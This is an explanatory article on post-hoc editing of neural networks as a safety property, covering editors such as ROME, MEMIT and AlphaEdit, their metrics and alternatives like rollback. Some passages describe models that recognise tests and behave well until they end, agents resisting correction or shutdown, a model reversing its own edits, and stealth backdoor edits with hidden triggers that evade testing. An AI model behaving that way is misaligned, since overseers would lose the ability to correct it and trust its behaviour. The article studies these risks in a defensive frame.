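# Post-hoc editability as a measurable safety property of trained models

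## What is post-hoc editing, and why might it matter for safety?

Post-hoc editing means changing a neural network after training to alter one fact, capability or behaviour while leaving the rest as it was. For example, a developer might want to correct a language model's out-of-date answer, or remove its ability to explain something the developer would rather it could not. Retraining from scratch would be thorough, but very expensive for a large model. An editor is an algorithm that modifies the model to make a requested change, aiming for the same result as retraining at a small part of the cost.

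A model's editability is how reliably a specified change can be made to it without causing other changes, for a stated method, kind of edit and budget. Researchers have treated editing as a distinct problem since about 2020, mostly for correcting facts. Whether editability also matters for safety depends on what else a developer can do about a faulty model.

### What there is to edit

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. Training sets the parameters through repeated small corrections. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state. The hidden states pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block reworks each token's hidden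 state separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

MLP blocks get most of the attention in editing research. In its simplest form the block takes a hidden state h and computes

h + W_out · σ(W_in · h)

where W_in and W_out are matrices of weights and σ is a simple function that lets strong signals through and damps weak ones. One can read W_in as a set of detectors for patterns in h, and W_out as the list of what to add to the hidden state when each detector responds. Ripa (2023), in *How model editing could help with the alignment problem*, describes the assumption behind one large family of editors, that these blocks work as a sort of database: a representation of "Eiffel Tower" goes in, and what comes out makes "Paris" a much likelier next word. Researchers accordingly write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object,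 here (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A typical edit swaps the object, Rome for Paris, and leaves the other two alone.

But nobody typed that triple into the model, so there is no row to look up and correct. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023), Eric Mitchell, who built several early editors as a doctoral student at Stanford, explained that a programmer can fix a bug in ordinary software by changing the source code, but the developer of a language model does not know which of its billions of parameters to change.

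*Weight-space programming* is a recent name for having a general-purpose language model read and rewrite another network's weights directly, with no training step. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a model rewrote 131,072 weights of the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B, 0.016% of the total. The edit raised Qwen's score on the maths test MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% and also improved its instruction-following. But the paper warns that an edit like this may come from search rather than from understanding what the weights do. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark whose rules prevent brute-force trial and error, found that current models still lack the precision to patch a large language model without "catastrophic collateral damage".

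### Retraining, fine-tuning, editing and unlearning

Full retraining starts from newly initialised weights and corrected data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Fine-tuning continues training a model's existing weights on a much smaller set of new examples. Developers use it to turn a raw pre-trained model into an assistant, a stage they call post-training, and to update models already in use. It is hard to make a single correction this way, because each example produces a gradient that specifies a small change to every weight in the network. Mitchell illustrated the problem with the arrival of a new British prime minister in 2022. A model adjusted too little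 answers "Rishi Sunak" only when the question is worded in one exact way, while a model adjusted too much also names Sunak as the prime minister of India. Further training can also degrade abilities unrelated to the new examples, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

*A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues, 2023) defines editing in terms of a starting model f₀ and an edit pair (xₑ, yₑ), where xₑ is an input, yₑ is the output the developer wants, and f₀(xₑ) ≠ yₑ. The editor returns a new model fₑ for which fₑ(xₑ) = yₑ. The change should carry over to inputs that amount to the same question, and the answers to all other inputs should stay the same. Measuring how well an edit meets these conditions takes some care. The word "edit" covers both methods that alter the model's weights and methods that leave the weights alone and attach a small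 extra module.

In unlearning, the developer supplies a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and usually a retain set, on which performance should hold up. The target tends to be a whole body of knowledge, such as the laboratory methods behind a dangerous pathogen, whereas an edit changes one fact. The techniques overlap, since many unlearning algorithms are fine-tuning with an unusual objective. But anyone can test an edit by asking the model the relevant question and checking for the new answer, and it is much harder to show that a model no longer has some piece of knowledge.

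### The case for correction after release

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a useful example because it gives dates for the discovery of an unwanted verbal habit and the attempts to remove it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked its verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming. The words became more common with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and a second investigation traced them to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward signal used to train that personality favoured answers that mentioned creatures. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, but the habit had spread to responses without it too. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026,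 removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It had the habit too, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the model's prompt in Codex, the company's coding tool.

The goblins were harmless, but the same timeline would be a safety problem if the model had instead fed users' delusions or been competent at something dangerous. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives several reasons to expect serious faults to slip past testing. Risk assessment methods are new, and models have an enormous range of uses. Some harms appear only when a model interacts with other systems or is targeted by determined attackers, and others build up over time. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. People also get more out of a model after its release by connecting it to tools or prompting it better, so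 a model that was safe at launch may not stay safe.

If faults will keep surfacing after release, much of a model's safety depends on how long each known fault remains uncorrected. Mazzia and colleagues conclude that because mistakes are inevitable, developers need to be able to correct them promptly. A model that can be corrected precisely would leave its users exposed to known faults for less time.

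The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the size of the benefit is easy to overstate. The life of a fault includes the time to notice it, to find its cause, to repair it and to roll out the repair, and editing speeds up only the repair. With the goblins, noticing and diagnosis took up most of the months. (An editor does not strictly need a diagnosis, since it works from the output the developer wants and not from the history of the output it gets. A good one might have dealt with the goblins in November, had anyone thought them worth the trouble.)

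Comparing editing with full retraining can also overstate how much editing saves. OpenAI released five major updates to an earlier model, GPT-4o, in roughly its first year, each with new post-training, which needs far less computing power than pre-training. For a fault that came in during post-training, as the goblins did, the saving is one more round of post-training, less the work of making the edit. The developer would have to test the result either way. The saving is much larger for something the model learned in pre-training, such as hazardous scientific knowledge, because removing the source material from the data means repeating pre-training.

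An edit that suppressed only the word "goblin" would have left the raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI also found among the tics. It would also have blocked legitimate uses of the word, such as in fairy tales. OpenAI noted that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The habit doesn't fit the triple format either, because it has no subject, relation and object to rewrite. Editing research developed around facts, but the faults a developer most wants to correct may be habits.

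Ripa goes further and doubts that editing facts can ever ensure good behaviour. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to help anyone find poisonous mushrooms, and overwrites every fact the model holds about their names and habitats. If the developer misses even one association, the model can still reveal the information. A user can also paste in a document about death caps, which restores the missing knowledge for that conversation. And a model with a harmful goal could still encourage foraging and dismiss the risks without knowing any facts about mushrooms. That last point seems right, and it limits what factual edits can do for safety. The pasted document is a weaker objection, since a user who already has it gains less from the model.

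### What an edit has to beat

Editability is useful only for what it adds to a developer's other remedies. OpenAI used two such remedies in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the rollout finished on a Friday and the problem was clear by Sunday. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before every conversation, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

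OpenAI dealt with a real safety fault in a few days by rolling the model back, without any post-hoc editing. Rollback is close to ideal when the fault is new and the last version was sound. It would have done little about the goblins, which had built up over several generations of models. OpenAI had no version of GPT-5.5 without the problem to go back to, and returning to an older model would have lost the other improvements made since.

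A system prompt is quick and easy to change, but it isn't part of the model's weights. Whoever controls the software around the model can remove any instruction in it. For example, OpenAI published, as a joke, a command that lets Codex users run GPT-5.5 without the goblin instruction.

Filters and access limits share that weakness. O'Brien and colleagues list the options: block particular users, cap their requests, filter outputs or disable features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Narrow blocks also tend to miss rewordings. In January 2026, Google removed its AI-written search summaries for specific queries about liver tests after the Guardian found that they misled patients. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that slightly reworded queries could still bring the summaries up. Mazzia and colleagues make the same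 criticism of hand-written override rules in general.

For facts that change, the strongest alternative to editing is probably retrieval, in which the model draws on an outside database as it answers. Mitchell compared this kind of approach to giving a student a notebook of corrections. Ten thousand corrections stored outside the model interfere with one another much less than ten thousand edits to the same weights. The line between the two approaches is not sharp, since Mitchell's own notebook system, SERAC, adds a module to the model and so usually counts as an editor. But an outside store can only add information, so it does nothing about hazardous knowledge already in the weights.

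Withdrawing a hosted model stops any fault in it, but also takes the model away from everyone who has come to rely on it. Withholding a model before release is easier. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as CBS News reports in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that modifying a deployed model, like shutting it down, takes away the stability needed by its users, including researchers who want to reproduce a result.

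An edit is part of the weights, so it stays in place when somebody runs the model on their own machine, whereas prompts, filters and databases stop mattering there. O'Brien and colleagues set openly released models aside for that reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" in that setting. If a developer really removes a capability before publishing the weights, every copy lacks it. The edit has to come before release because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, once the weights are public nobody can roll back all the existing copies, and the developer cannot make users adopt a corrected version. Stolen weights raise the same problem.

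### Who may change the model

Editability differs from corrigibility, an older idea in AI safety that concerns what an agent does when somebody tries to correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes requested through designated channels. Such goals are hard to construct because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being altered or switched off, since it would then achieve less of the goal. The paper's remedy is to score each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent could have refused updates without giving anything up, so the agent gains nothing by actually blocking an update. Agents with such goals accepted shutdown and changes of goal in simple navigation puzzles and in tests with language models that wrote code.

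The developer of an autonomous agent needs it to be both corrigible and editable. Even if the agent accepts every correction, the developer may have no editing method that can change one thing without breaking several others. And a model whose weights are easy to edit may still work to prevent the edit if it acts as an agent with goals of its own. Ripa raises the possibility that a sufficiently complex model could infer that someone had edited it and try to reverse the change. For a chatbot that only answers questions, the editability of its weights may be all that matters.

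A developer wants to be able to change a model while preventing others from undoing its safeguards, and these goals can conflict. Ordinary security allows both for a hosted model, because outsiders have no direct access to the weights, but anyone can modify a model whose weights are open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how malicious users can fine-tune such a model for harmful purposes or reverse its earlier safety training. Tamper resistance is how well safeguards survive these changes. Developers and outsiders have the same weights, so whatever lets a developer easily remove a capability may also let someone else restore it.

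## How can a model's editability be measured?

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) contains an early formal definition of editing, and most later measures build on it. Write θ for all of a network's weights and f(x, θ) for its output on an input x. The developer expresses the wanted change as a function l_e of the weights, built so that l_e ≤ 0 exactly when the network behaves as requested. An editor is then a function

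θ̂ = Edit(θ, l_e)

that returns new weights θ̂ with l_e(θ̂) ≤ 0. If an image classifier should give the label y* to a picture x, a suitable choice is

l_e(θ̂) = max_y log p(y | x, θ̂) − log p(y* | x, θ̂)

where p is the probability the network assigns to a label. The first term belongs to the most probable label, so the difference is zero when that label is y* and positive otherwise.

Sinitsin and colleagues require an editor to be reliable, local and efficient. A perfectly reliable editor meets the constraint every time. Real editors don't, so researchers report a share:

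reliability = edits that produce the requested output on the edited prompt / edits requested

Locality means leaving other inputs alone. Given a control set of unrelated inputs, a local editor keeps this number small:

share of control inputs x for which f(x, θ̂) ≠ f(x, θ)

Efficiency is the time and memory the editor needs. The same paper reports drawdown, the change in the network's error rate on other inputs after an edit:

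drawdown = average over edits of |error(θ̂) − error(θ)|

Drawdown is easy to compute, but it can hide changes. An edit that broke ten correct answers and fixed ten wrong ones would have a drawdown of zero, even though it changed twenty outputs.

Nothing in this definition covers rewordings. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, added generality, which requires an edit to hold for reworded prompts as well. They write N(xₑ, yₑ) for the set of inputs equivalent to the edited one, with their correct outputs. Generality is accuracy on that set, and their "edit success" score combines it with reliability:

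ES = average of 1[argmax_y p(y | x′, θ̂) = y′], over (x′, y′) drawn from N(xₑ, yₑ) and the edit itself

The bracket counts 1 if the model's most probable output is the right one and 0 if not. For locality they compare whole probability distributions before and after the edit:

average over unrelated x of KL( p(· | x, θ) ‖ p(· | x, θ̂) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Drawdown can be measured as lost accuracy or, for models that write free text, as the rise in perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text.

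### What counts as the right answer

Checking an edit to a classifier is simple because the classifier outputs one label. A language model outputs a string of tokens, and the measured success of an edit depends heavily on how that string is scored.

Many editing papers test edits with teacher forcing, in which the tester feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. An early mistake can't affect later predictions, because the tester replaces it with the correct token. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared this with a test closer to ordinary use, in which the model writes its own answer until it stops and another language model grades the result. They made single edits with six editors on three models, using questions that each model had previously got wrong. Average reliability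 fell from 96% with teacher forcing to 39% in the second test. The editor GRACE fell the most, from above 98% to below 2%, mainly because the edited models gave the right answer and then continued with wrong information.

Another common test counts an edit as successful if the new answer is more probable than the old one, even if the model would never write either. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that after 1,000 simultaneous edits by MEND, the editor from Mitchell and colleagues' paper, 51.5% passed this test, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random. Only 1.8% passed when the model had to write the new answer and leave out the old one.

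The scoring method can change which editor ranks first. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) tested four editors on the model GPT-J with CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. MEMIT came first when they compared probabilities and last when they checked the answer token by token. Searching the generated text for the right string can also give a model credit when it hasn't answered the question. One model, asked where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, kept generating text until it mentioned that he was born in Rome, and the string match counted "Rome" as a correct answer.

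Locality scores are no more reliable, because many tests compare the edited model with a reference answer from the dataset and ignore what the model answered before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) put 2,000 such questions to an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its answers matched the reference on only a third of them. Under teacher forcing, it scored 41% on the questions it could answer and 38% on the ones it couldn't. The test hardly measured knowledge, because once the tester has supplied "Massachusetts", a model will predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Liu and colleagues argue for comparing the model's output distributions before and after the edit, as Mitchell and colleagues' formula already did.

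Even a perfect comparison covers only the behaviour that evaluators chose to test. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) describes a model that did as well as before editing on multiple-choice reasoning but much worse at judging when to believe a document in its prompt. The usual scores miss this because they measure the model's answers, not how it chooses between sources.

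### Separating the model from the editor

If an editor scores badly on a model, the model may be hard to edit or the editor may be poor. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, editor, kind of edit, budget (the number of edits and the computing power for each) and later pressure (whatever happens to the model after editing, such as more training).

The choice of editor alone can make a large difference to a model's measured editability. Sinitsin and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to one image classifier, a ResNet-18 with a 6.3% error rate, with each of six variants of gradient descent. All six succeeded at least 96% of the time, but drawdown ranged from 1.77% to 19.4%. Restricting plain gradient descent to the first group of layers, instead of letting it change the whole network, raised drawdown from 3.8% to 18.3%.

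Measured editability varies with the kind of edit and the number of edits made at once. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one fine-tuning editor reached 87% reliability on CounterFact and 56% on the question set ZsRE, with the same model and scoring. Mitchell and colleagues found that MEND's success on a small model fell from 98% for one edit to 67% for 125 simultaneous edits.

To separate the model from the editor, a researcher can run several editors on one model, run one editor on many models, or best of all fill in the whole grid. One can then split each score into parts:

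score(model, editor) = overall average + model effect + editor effect + interaction

The interaction is the remaining effect of how well a particular editor suits a particular model. Yang and colleagues' results include a small grid of this kind. These are their reliability scores under realistic marking, in per cent. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and ROME and MEMIT rewrite chosen MLP weights. MEND uses small trained networks to turn a gradient into an edit, while WISE and GRACE attach extra memory.

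| Editor | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 58.5 | 55.5 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| MEND | 33.3 | 54.4 | not run |
| WISE | 21.6 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

For the five editors that ran on every model, average scores range from 34% to 41% across models and from 2% to 61% across editors. Nearly all of the variation therefore comes from the editor, and the rest partly reflects how particular editors interact with particular models. Mistral appears much easier to edit than Llama-2 when tested with MEND, but the order reverses with WISE. The comparison covers only three models of similar size, and each was tested on its own set of failed questions. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of calling a model "hard to edit" based on one method.

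Mitchell and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Plain fine-tuning succeeded on 55% of edits to GPT-Neo and 80% of edits to the larger GPT-J. MEND, the better editor, succeeded on 81% and 88%, reducing the apparent difference between the models from 25 points to 7.

One could define a model's editability as the best score that any known editor reaches on it within a given budget. This is probably the most useful definition for a developer, who can choose the editor. The score is only a lower bound, though, because someone may later build a better editor. *ALOE* (2026) tested editors on streams of up to 1,301 edits. The older editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost almost all their reliability on CounterFact with two Llama models. Results from those three alone would have suggested that the models could not absorb so many edits, but the paper's new editor kept its reliability between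 95.5% and 99.9% on every model and dataset tested. Its generality was only 22% to 47%, below the best of the older editors, so the choice of best editor depends on which score is used.

### Intrinsic dimension

All the scores so far require editing the model first. In *Stealth edits to large language models*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead propose estimating the intrinsic dimension of the unedited model's feature vectors. A feature vector here is the hidden state at the end of a prompt, at a chosen layer, rescaled to length one.

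Their edits target single prompts. In one MLP block, the editor overwrites one row of W_in with a detector for the prompt, and the matching column of W_out with a vector that makes the model produce the corrected answer. Let τ be the feature vector of the target prompt and φ(p) that of any other prompt p. The detector fires on p when

⟨φ(p), τ⟩ ≥ 1 − t

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product and t is a small threshold. In the experiments t was 0.005, so the two vectors had to point within about 5.7 degrees of each other.

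The edit does damage if unrelated prompts also fall inside that narrow cone, which is less likely the more the model's feature vectors spread out. Intrinsic dimension measures the spread. For a distribution D of vectors and a threshold δ, the definition is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P( ⟨x − y, y⟩ ≥ δ )

with x and y drawn independently from D. With δ = 0, the inequality holds when x reaches at least as far as y in y's own direction, so that a flat cut at y fails to separate them. If that rarely happens, n is large. The constants make n(D, 0) equal to d for vectors spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball.

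Sutton and colleagues prove that if prompts come at random from some source whose feature vectors have distribution D, then

P(the edit fires on a random prompt) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2)

where n is the intrinsic dimension at δ = 2t(t − 2). The proof is short. The probability that two independent prompts both set off the detector is the square of the probability that one does. If both do, their vectors lie in the same cone, which puts them close enough together to satisfy the inequality in the definition of n. That inequality holds with probability 2^(−(1 + n)), and taking the square root gives the bound.

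For layer 18 of GPT-J the paper gives two values of n, which lead to

n = 16.7: 2^(−8.85) ≈ 0.0022, or about 1 prompt in 460

n = 13.9: 2^(−7.45) ≈ 0.0057, or about 1 prompt in 175

so every two extra dimensions halve the bound. The model and the layer are the same in both cases. The higher value is for the paper's own "jet-pack" editor, an added block that subtracts the average feature vector before rescaling, and the lower one is for GRACE, which doesn't. Even this measure of the model, then, depends partly on the editor.

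Sutton and colleagues tested GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Mamba 1.4B, whose architecture differs from the other two. They made 1,000 edits from each of two datasets, one at a time, at various depths. In middle and later layers, almost no other prompt set off a detector. Early layers had lower intrinsic dimension and weaker guarantees. Edits worked best about halfway through the model, where intrinsic dimension peaked. They then used a jet-pack to put 10,000 edits into GPT-J at once. All 10,000 still worked, and the false-positive rate was zero on Wikipedia text and 0.02% on other prompts from the same dataset as the edits.

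That last result is impressive, but the theorem doesn't explain it, because its bound covers only one detector. The simplest way to get a guarantee for several edits is to add up their individual bounds, but at 1 in 460 each, the total passes 100% before the 500th edit. The case for making thousands of edits this way therefore rests on the experiments.

The same mathematics applies to edits that an attacker plants secretly. Suppose the attacker picks a trigger at random from a large family, such as one question with random typos. Sutton and colleagues prove that any fixed test prompt sets off the planted edit with probability at most 2^(−(1 + n)/2), where n is now the intrinsic dimension of the possible triggers' feature vectors. In their tests, other misspellings of the same question rarely set it off. They conclude that a more editable model is also more vulnerable to such attacks, because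 the high intrinsic dimension that keeps a repair from misfiring also keeps a hidden edit from showing up in testing.

Intrinsic dimension is a narrow measure of editability. It bounds how often an edit tied to a single prompt fires where it shouldn't, so it measures only locality. Sutton and colleagues did not measure generality, and they expect edits that generalise to misfire more. Intrinsic dimension also doesn't measure ripple effects, the changes to other facts that follow logically from an edited one. For example, an edit could move the Eiffel Tower to Rome for one exact prompt and never fire on anything else, while the model still gives directions to the tower from the Gare du Nord in Paris.

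### Other measures taken before editing

ROME and MEMIT don't use a detector. They change W_out in a way that affects every input a little, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For this family, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive a different quantity. These editors treat W_out as a store in which a vector called a key retrieves a fact. An edit to the fact with key kₑ disturbs the fact with key kⱼ in proportion to

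p(kₑ, kⱼ) = (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ kⱼ) / (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ kₑ)

where C is a matrix that records how the model's keys vary together. If p were zero for every pair of different facts, edits would never interfere. Hu and colleagues computed it for 128 facts in 11 models and found interference in every layer of every model. In the first layer of four models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a value above 0.95. According to the formula, an edit there that made French the native language of one would do the same to the other.

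Hu and colleagues found the least overlap in early layers, while Sutton and colleagues found the lowest intrinsic dimension there. Early layers therefore look like the best place to edit when judged by overlap and the worst when judged by intrinsic dimension. The results are compatible because they concern different vectors and different editors, but they make it harder to describe a model's editability with a single number.

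Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, test a simpler predictor. They measure the cosine similarity between the hidden states for two facts at one middle layer. The higher the similarity, the more an edit to one fact should disturb the other. Across five editors and three models, the rank correlation between similarity and observed disturbance was between 0.70 and 0.92. They chose the pairs of facts to span a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise a correlation, so a random sample might give a lower figure. Still, the predictor worked for every editor they tried, which suggests that some of the damage comes from the model. A developer can use it to choose which facts to check after an edit, but nobody has shown that it can rank models by editability.

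### A worked scorecard

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. A developer attempts 1,000 factual edits, each on a fresh copy of the model, and runs four tests on each copy in sequence. An edit that fails any test is eliminated.

| Test | Edits still passing | Share of the 1,000 | Share of those that passed the previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the requested answer | 960 | 96% | 96% |
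| Also gets the consequences right | 700 | 70% | 73% |
| Also leaves unrelated behaviour intact | 640 | 64% | 91% |
| Also survives later training | 400 | 40% | 62.5% |

A paper that reported only reliability would give a headline figure of 96%, even though only 40% of the edits did everything asked of them.

Averaging an editor's scores hides what share of its edits passed every test. *KLOD* (2026) summarises an editor by the arithmetic mean of four scores (reliability, generality, locality and general capability), but cautions that the mean is only descriptive. *HoReN* (2026) uses the geometric mean of reliability, generality and locality. For the last column of the table, either kind of mean is about 80%, twice the share of edits that passed every test.

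Readers can't calculate how many edits pass every test from the separate score for each test. If 80% of edits pass one test and 80% pass another, the share passing both could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on whether the same edits fail. Researchers would have to publish the results for each edit, or at least the joint pass rate.

The condition "leaves unrelated behaviour intact" needs a cut-off, such as no more than one changed answer in a fixed set of 500. Testing each edit on a fresh copy of the model shows which edit caused any damage, but the last test then requires 1,000 separate training runs. Putting all the edits into one copy takes far less compute and is closer to real use, but locality becomes a single score for the whole batch, and an edit may fail because of the others. A sample of 1,000 is large enough for most purposes, with a margin of error of about three percentage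 points around the 40%.

The last row also depends heavily on the kind of later training, so the 400 in the table would mean little to a developer who planned a different kind. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning all of a model's weights undid far more edits than LoRA, which uses less compute by training only a small add-on. Edits made with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT, were easier to undo than those made with MEMIT. In one case, fine-tuning on unrelated data even raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits by about three points. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) likewise found that an edit's survival depends on the editor and on the task the model learns afterwards.

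## How do the main editing methods work?

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the best-known editors that change a model's weights, use a method called locate-then-edit. They find the layers that seem to hold a fact, then calculate a change to the weights there.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a technique called causal tracing. Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". The researcher first runs the model normally and records every hidden state. Next comes a run with random noise added to the tokens of "Space Needle", which hides the subject and makes "Seattle" much less likely. Then the researcher repeats the noisy run but puts back one clean hidden state, at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about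 the answer:

effect of a state = P(Seattle | noise, state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the contributions of MLP blocks at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. States near the end of the model, on the last token of the prompt, also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to output the answer there.

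Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve stored facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then moves this information to the end of the prompt.

### ROME

Locate-then-edit methods treat an MLP block's W_out matrix as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the vector k = σ(W_in · h), which gives how strongly each neuron responds to the block's input h, and the value is the output v = W_out · k. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the tower and the value contains facts about it, such as its city. One matrix can store many such pairs, though similar keys interfere.

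Suppose a developer wants ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME gets the key kₑ by running the model on the name after 50 short random pieces of text and averaging the results. To get the new value vₑ, it searches by gradient descent for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris". The search includes a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. No weights have changed yet. ROME then replaces W, the W_out matrix of one chosen layer, with

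Ŵ = W + (vₑ − W kₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀ C⁻¹ kₑ)

where C records how keys vary together, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by kₑ gives exactly vₑ. Of all the changes that do this, ROME's causes the least total squared error on the pairs already in the memory.

The update has rank one, so it shifts every output in the same direction, vₑ − W kₑ, and only the size of the shift varies. For another key kⱼ, the shift is the intended change multiplied by p(kₑ, kⱼ), the overlap measure that Hu and colleagues computed for pairs of facts.

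Meng and colleagues made 7,500 separate CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL. These are their scores in per cent, with locality measured on similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

| Editor | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
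| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well on all three. But this was on the lenient test that compares the probabilities of two answers, and ROME did much worse in Yang and colleagues' more realistic tests. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. After ROME changes the fact "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the model can still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark.

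### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with MEMIT. Put the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix K₁, and the gaps between their wanted and current values in a matrix R. The change to one layer is then

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old facts count against the new ones. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT pursue the same objective, except that ROME requires the new pair to be exact and MEMIT accepts a compromise between new and old. The compromise is what lets MEMIT solve for a whole batch in one calculation.

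MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers to keep the change to each one small. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds the hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model produce each new fact. The edit to layer 3 then closes a sixth of the gap between the current state and this target, the edit to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT recalculates the keys after editing each layer, because a change to one layer alters the inputs to those above it.

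After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had a reliability of 98.9%, a generality of 88.6% and a locality of 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50% on each, the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

### Protecting other facts with AlphaEdit

A small example shows how edits interfere. Suppose keys have only two dimensions and C is the identity matrix, so that it drops out of ROME's formula. The developer wants to change the output for the key (1, 0) by some vector r. ROME's update is

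Δ = r · (1, 0)

which moves the output for any key by r times the key's first number. The output for (1, 0) moves by r, as intended. But a second fact with the key (0.6, 0.8) moves by 0.6 r, or 60% of the intended change, although nobody asked for it to move at all.

To protect the second fact, remove from (1, 0) the part that points along (0.6, 0.8):

(1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This vector is at right angles to the protected key. It moves the edited key by only 0.64 r, so divide it by 0.64 to restore the full change:

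Δ′ = r · (1, −0.75)

Now (1, 0) moves by r and (0.6, 0.8) doesn't move. The update is larger, since the length of (1, −0.75) is 1.25. For keys of length one with overlap c, the update must be 1/√(1 − c²) times as large, or 3.2 times at an overlap of 0.95. If the keys are identical, no update can move one without moving the other.

Protecting some keys can also shift the damage to others. ROME's original update did not change the output for a third key, (0, 1), but the protected update changes it by −0.75 r. Protecting (0, 1) as well would leave no direction free for the edit.

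Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this idea to real models, whose keys have thousands of dimensions. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and build a projection P onto the directions that those keys don't use. Any update of the form ΔP then satisfies

(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

so the outputs for the preserved keys stay exactly the same. AlphaEdit finds the best update of this form, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits. In GPT-J, 2,000 edits in batches of 100 worked about as well with MEMIT as with AlphaEdit. In Llama 3 8B, MEMIT's reliability was 66% and AlphaEdit's 99%.

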